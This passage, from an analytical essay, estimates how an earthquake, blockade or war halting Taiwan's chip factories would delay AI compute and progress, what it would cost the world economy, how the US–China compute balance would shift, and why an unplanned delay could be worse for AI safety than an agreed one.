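| Current growth, a tenth survives and grows 2.5-fold a year | 45% | 24% | 16% |

Surviving factories help much more if they can expand. The growth trend may be too high a standard for measuring the loss, because Epoch AI estimates that AI companies are already investing close to $1 trillion a year and doubts that this spending can keep growing quickly unless AI transforms the economy. If chip sales would otherwise have stayed at their 2026 level, then after three years without production developers would have 35 percent of the computing power they would have had.

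### How long recovery would take

Earthquakes have so far caused the shortest stoppages. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours. But the epicentre was near the east coast, and most of the company's fabs are in the west. A strong earthquake close to them could do much more damage.

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects chip stocks to run out within weeks if Taiwan can neither export chips nor import what it needs to make them. If the factories had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended.

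Electricity would be an early problem, since Taiwan generates 30 to 40 percent of its power from gas that arrives by ship. Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, warned that interrupting Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning and called the supply chain resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

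The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 partly supported the ministry's view. It blocked a fifth of the world's liquefied gas and about a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that chip production was unlikely to be interrupted, because chipmakers could outbid other buyers. TSMC spent under 3 percent of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. Outbidding other buyers would not help, however, if ships could not reach Taiwan.

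A war could destroy the fabs or scatter the people who run them. A new fab takes two to three years to build, and moving a chip to another company's process also takes years, according to Stratechery. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

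These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A competitor could match TSMC's technology long before matching its output. Even so, 20 months seems too short for AI chips, since even TSMC needs longer than that to build a fab in Taiwan. Fifteen years seems too long for AI, because AI developers could outbid almost any other buyer for the first chips from new factories.

There seems to be no published estimate of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's advanced packaging, but TSMC increased its own capacity nearly fivefold in two years. If companies elsewhere expanded at that pace from a tenth of today's world capacity, they would need almost three years to restore the total. They would have to do so without many of TSMC's engineers and suppliers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone depends on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'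 *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

| What has to recover | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Undamaged fabs after an earthquake | Hours to weeks |
| Intact fabs left idle by a blockade | Months |
| Chip designs moved to Samsung or Intel | Years |
| A destroyed fab | At least two to three years, then time to raise yields |
| Most of the world's advanced packaging | About three years or more |

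### From lost chips to delayed AI

If production stops for a year and then resumes at its old level and growth rate, compute follows roughly its old path a year late. If the factories are destroyed, the delay is longer because production restarts from a lower level. Suppose that rebuilding takes three years and the new factories begin with a fifth of the old output. If output then grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes another 21 months to return to its level before the stoppage.

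How much this delays AI depends on how much of its recent progress came from growth in compute. If nearly all of it did, AI would be delayed by at most as long as compute is. If only about half did, and progress from other sources continued unchanged, time horizons would still double about every seven and a half months during a stoppage. The table shows the estimated delay in reaching a time horizon of 2,000 hours, starting from 27 hours.

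| Event | Delay in compute | Delay in AI if compute drives nearly all progress | Delay in AI if compute drives about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake that stops production for 3 months | 3 months | up to 3 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Year-long blockade, then 3 months to restart | 15 months | up to 15 months | 8 months |
| War that destroys the factories | 57 months | up to 57 months | 24 months |

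The last column may underestimate the delay from a long stoppage, because the half of AI progress that does not come from growth in compute still needs chips to run experiments and AI assistants. All the delays would be shorter if AI had already taken over AI research and could keep improving quickly on the chips already installed.

Most AGI forecasts leave out the risk of a war over Taiwan, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out. When the post appeared, the prediction site Manifold gave a 37 percent chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 22 percent chance by the end of 2027. The post's author, who claims no special knowledge of China, thought the 22 percent figure was perhaps a bit high. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics thought war was probably not imminent. If war had a one-in-five chance of delaying AGI by three years, the average forecast date would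 be about seven months later, but the most likely date would not change.

### How developers would respond

The largest developers could make up for about a year of lost growth in research compute by outbidding other users for chips and shifting chips from serving customers to research. A year-long blockade might therefore delay the leading laboratories very little while forcing everyone else to pay more for AI or do without it.

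The reserve of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic could gain by outbidding other users is shrinking. The two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with a scenario in which they start with a fifth, grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, and reach about 80 percent within five years. If Taiwan's factories stopped then, the two companies would have few other users to outbid.

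OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns most of the hardware it uses, so it could favour its own laboratory when contracts with outside customers ended. The developers that rent would also need money while they were giving up revenue and investors might have less to give them.

Data centres would keep old chips running because they couldn't replace them. Old chips would be better suited to research than to running AI agents, which depends heavily on fast memory and connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so old chips would fall behind sooner at running agents. Researchers would have more reason to look for methods that save compute, but fewer chips to test them on.

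### What a stoppage would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. That is more than the first-year damage from the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. A year-long blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3 percent of global output, though Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade would end much sooner.

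| Fall in first-year output | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The estimates combine losses from missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. Output in industries that use chips is assumed to fall in proportion to the chip supply, because a car missing one chip cannot leave the factory. In a blockade, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics would fall by 60 percent, and production of cars and household electronics by 30 percent. Stockpiles could reduce the real losses. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output.

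The American figure is probably too low. It leaves out the critical minerals that China would stop selling, and the model may underestimate how far share prices would fall, because investors have put so much money into AI.

An older estimate from the Rhodium Group is much lower, at $1.6 trillion for a year-long blockade. It covers only the losses of industries that use the chips, and the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* calls it conservative. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) warns that even the Hormuz closure, which raised fears of a world recession, would be minor compared with a Taiwan crisis.

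A planned halt in AI chip production would cost far less than a war over Taiwan, because factories could keep making chips for phones and cars. The halt would end nearly all of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but the war's first-year cost is about 25 times what those sales bring in annually.

### Who would come out ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues that if China invaded Taiwan, AI in Western countries would suffer far more than AI in China. The West relies on Taiwan for nearly all of its new AI chips, whereas China is building its own supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations says China already seems to assume it must build its AI industry without Taiwan. Chinese regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips.

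That argument is about new chips, but for several years the chips each country already had would matter more. If the present shares hold, the United States will have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. Huawei planned to make at most 600,000 that year. At that rate, China would need more than 50 years to catch up, even if the United States made no more chips. If Chinese production doubled every year, China would catch up in the fifth year. Faster growth is possible, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to struggle without foreign memory chips.

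China also depends on foreign chips for much of its AI. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down harder on smuggling, and Chinese companies would probably lose the computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that China's whole economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as America's. So a stoppage would probably preserve the American lead in computing power at first. The longer it lasted, the more that lead would depend on whether American or Chinese factories expanded faster, assuming neither side bombed or hacked the other's.

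### Why an unplanned delay could be less safe

A two-year delay caused by a war would probably do less for safety than a two-year delay reached by agreement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if leaders came to see AGI as decisive during a conflict, this would likely lead to secret government projects and attacks on data centres, leaving little room for safety research. The armed forces would also want chips from a stock that had stopped growing, and alignment researchers would struggle to compete with them.

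Two countries at war would not let each other's inspectors into their data centres, so each would have to guess what the other was doing with the chips it already had. Each could reasonably suspect the other of rushing to build AGI, and respond by doing the same.

No one would choose when the delay began or ended, either. It might come before researchers had models worth studying, and after a severe shortage, governments would want to rebuild as fast as they could. By then, better algorithms would make each new chip more useful than before the war. The new factories would probably be in more countries, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce. A peace settlement might also give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, especially if American leaders did not yet think AGI was important.

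A short blockade that ended peacefully might be less harmful. Governments would have seen how much AI depends on a few factories, and the two sides would still be talking. But governments could learn this from a study, without risking a confrontation between nuclear powers.
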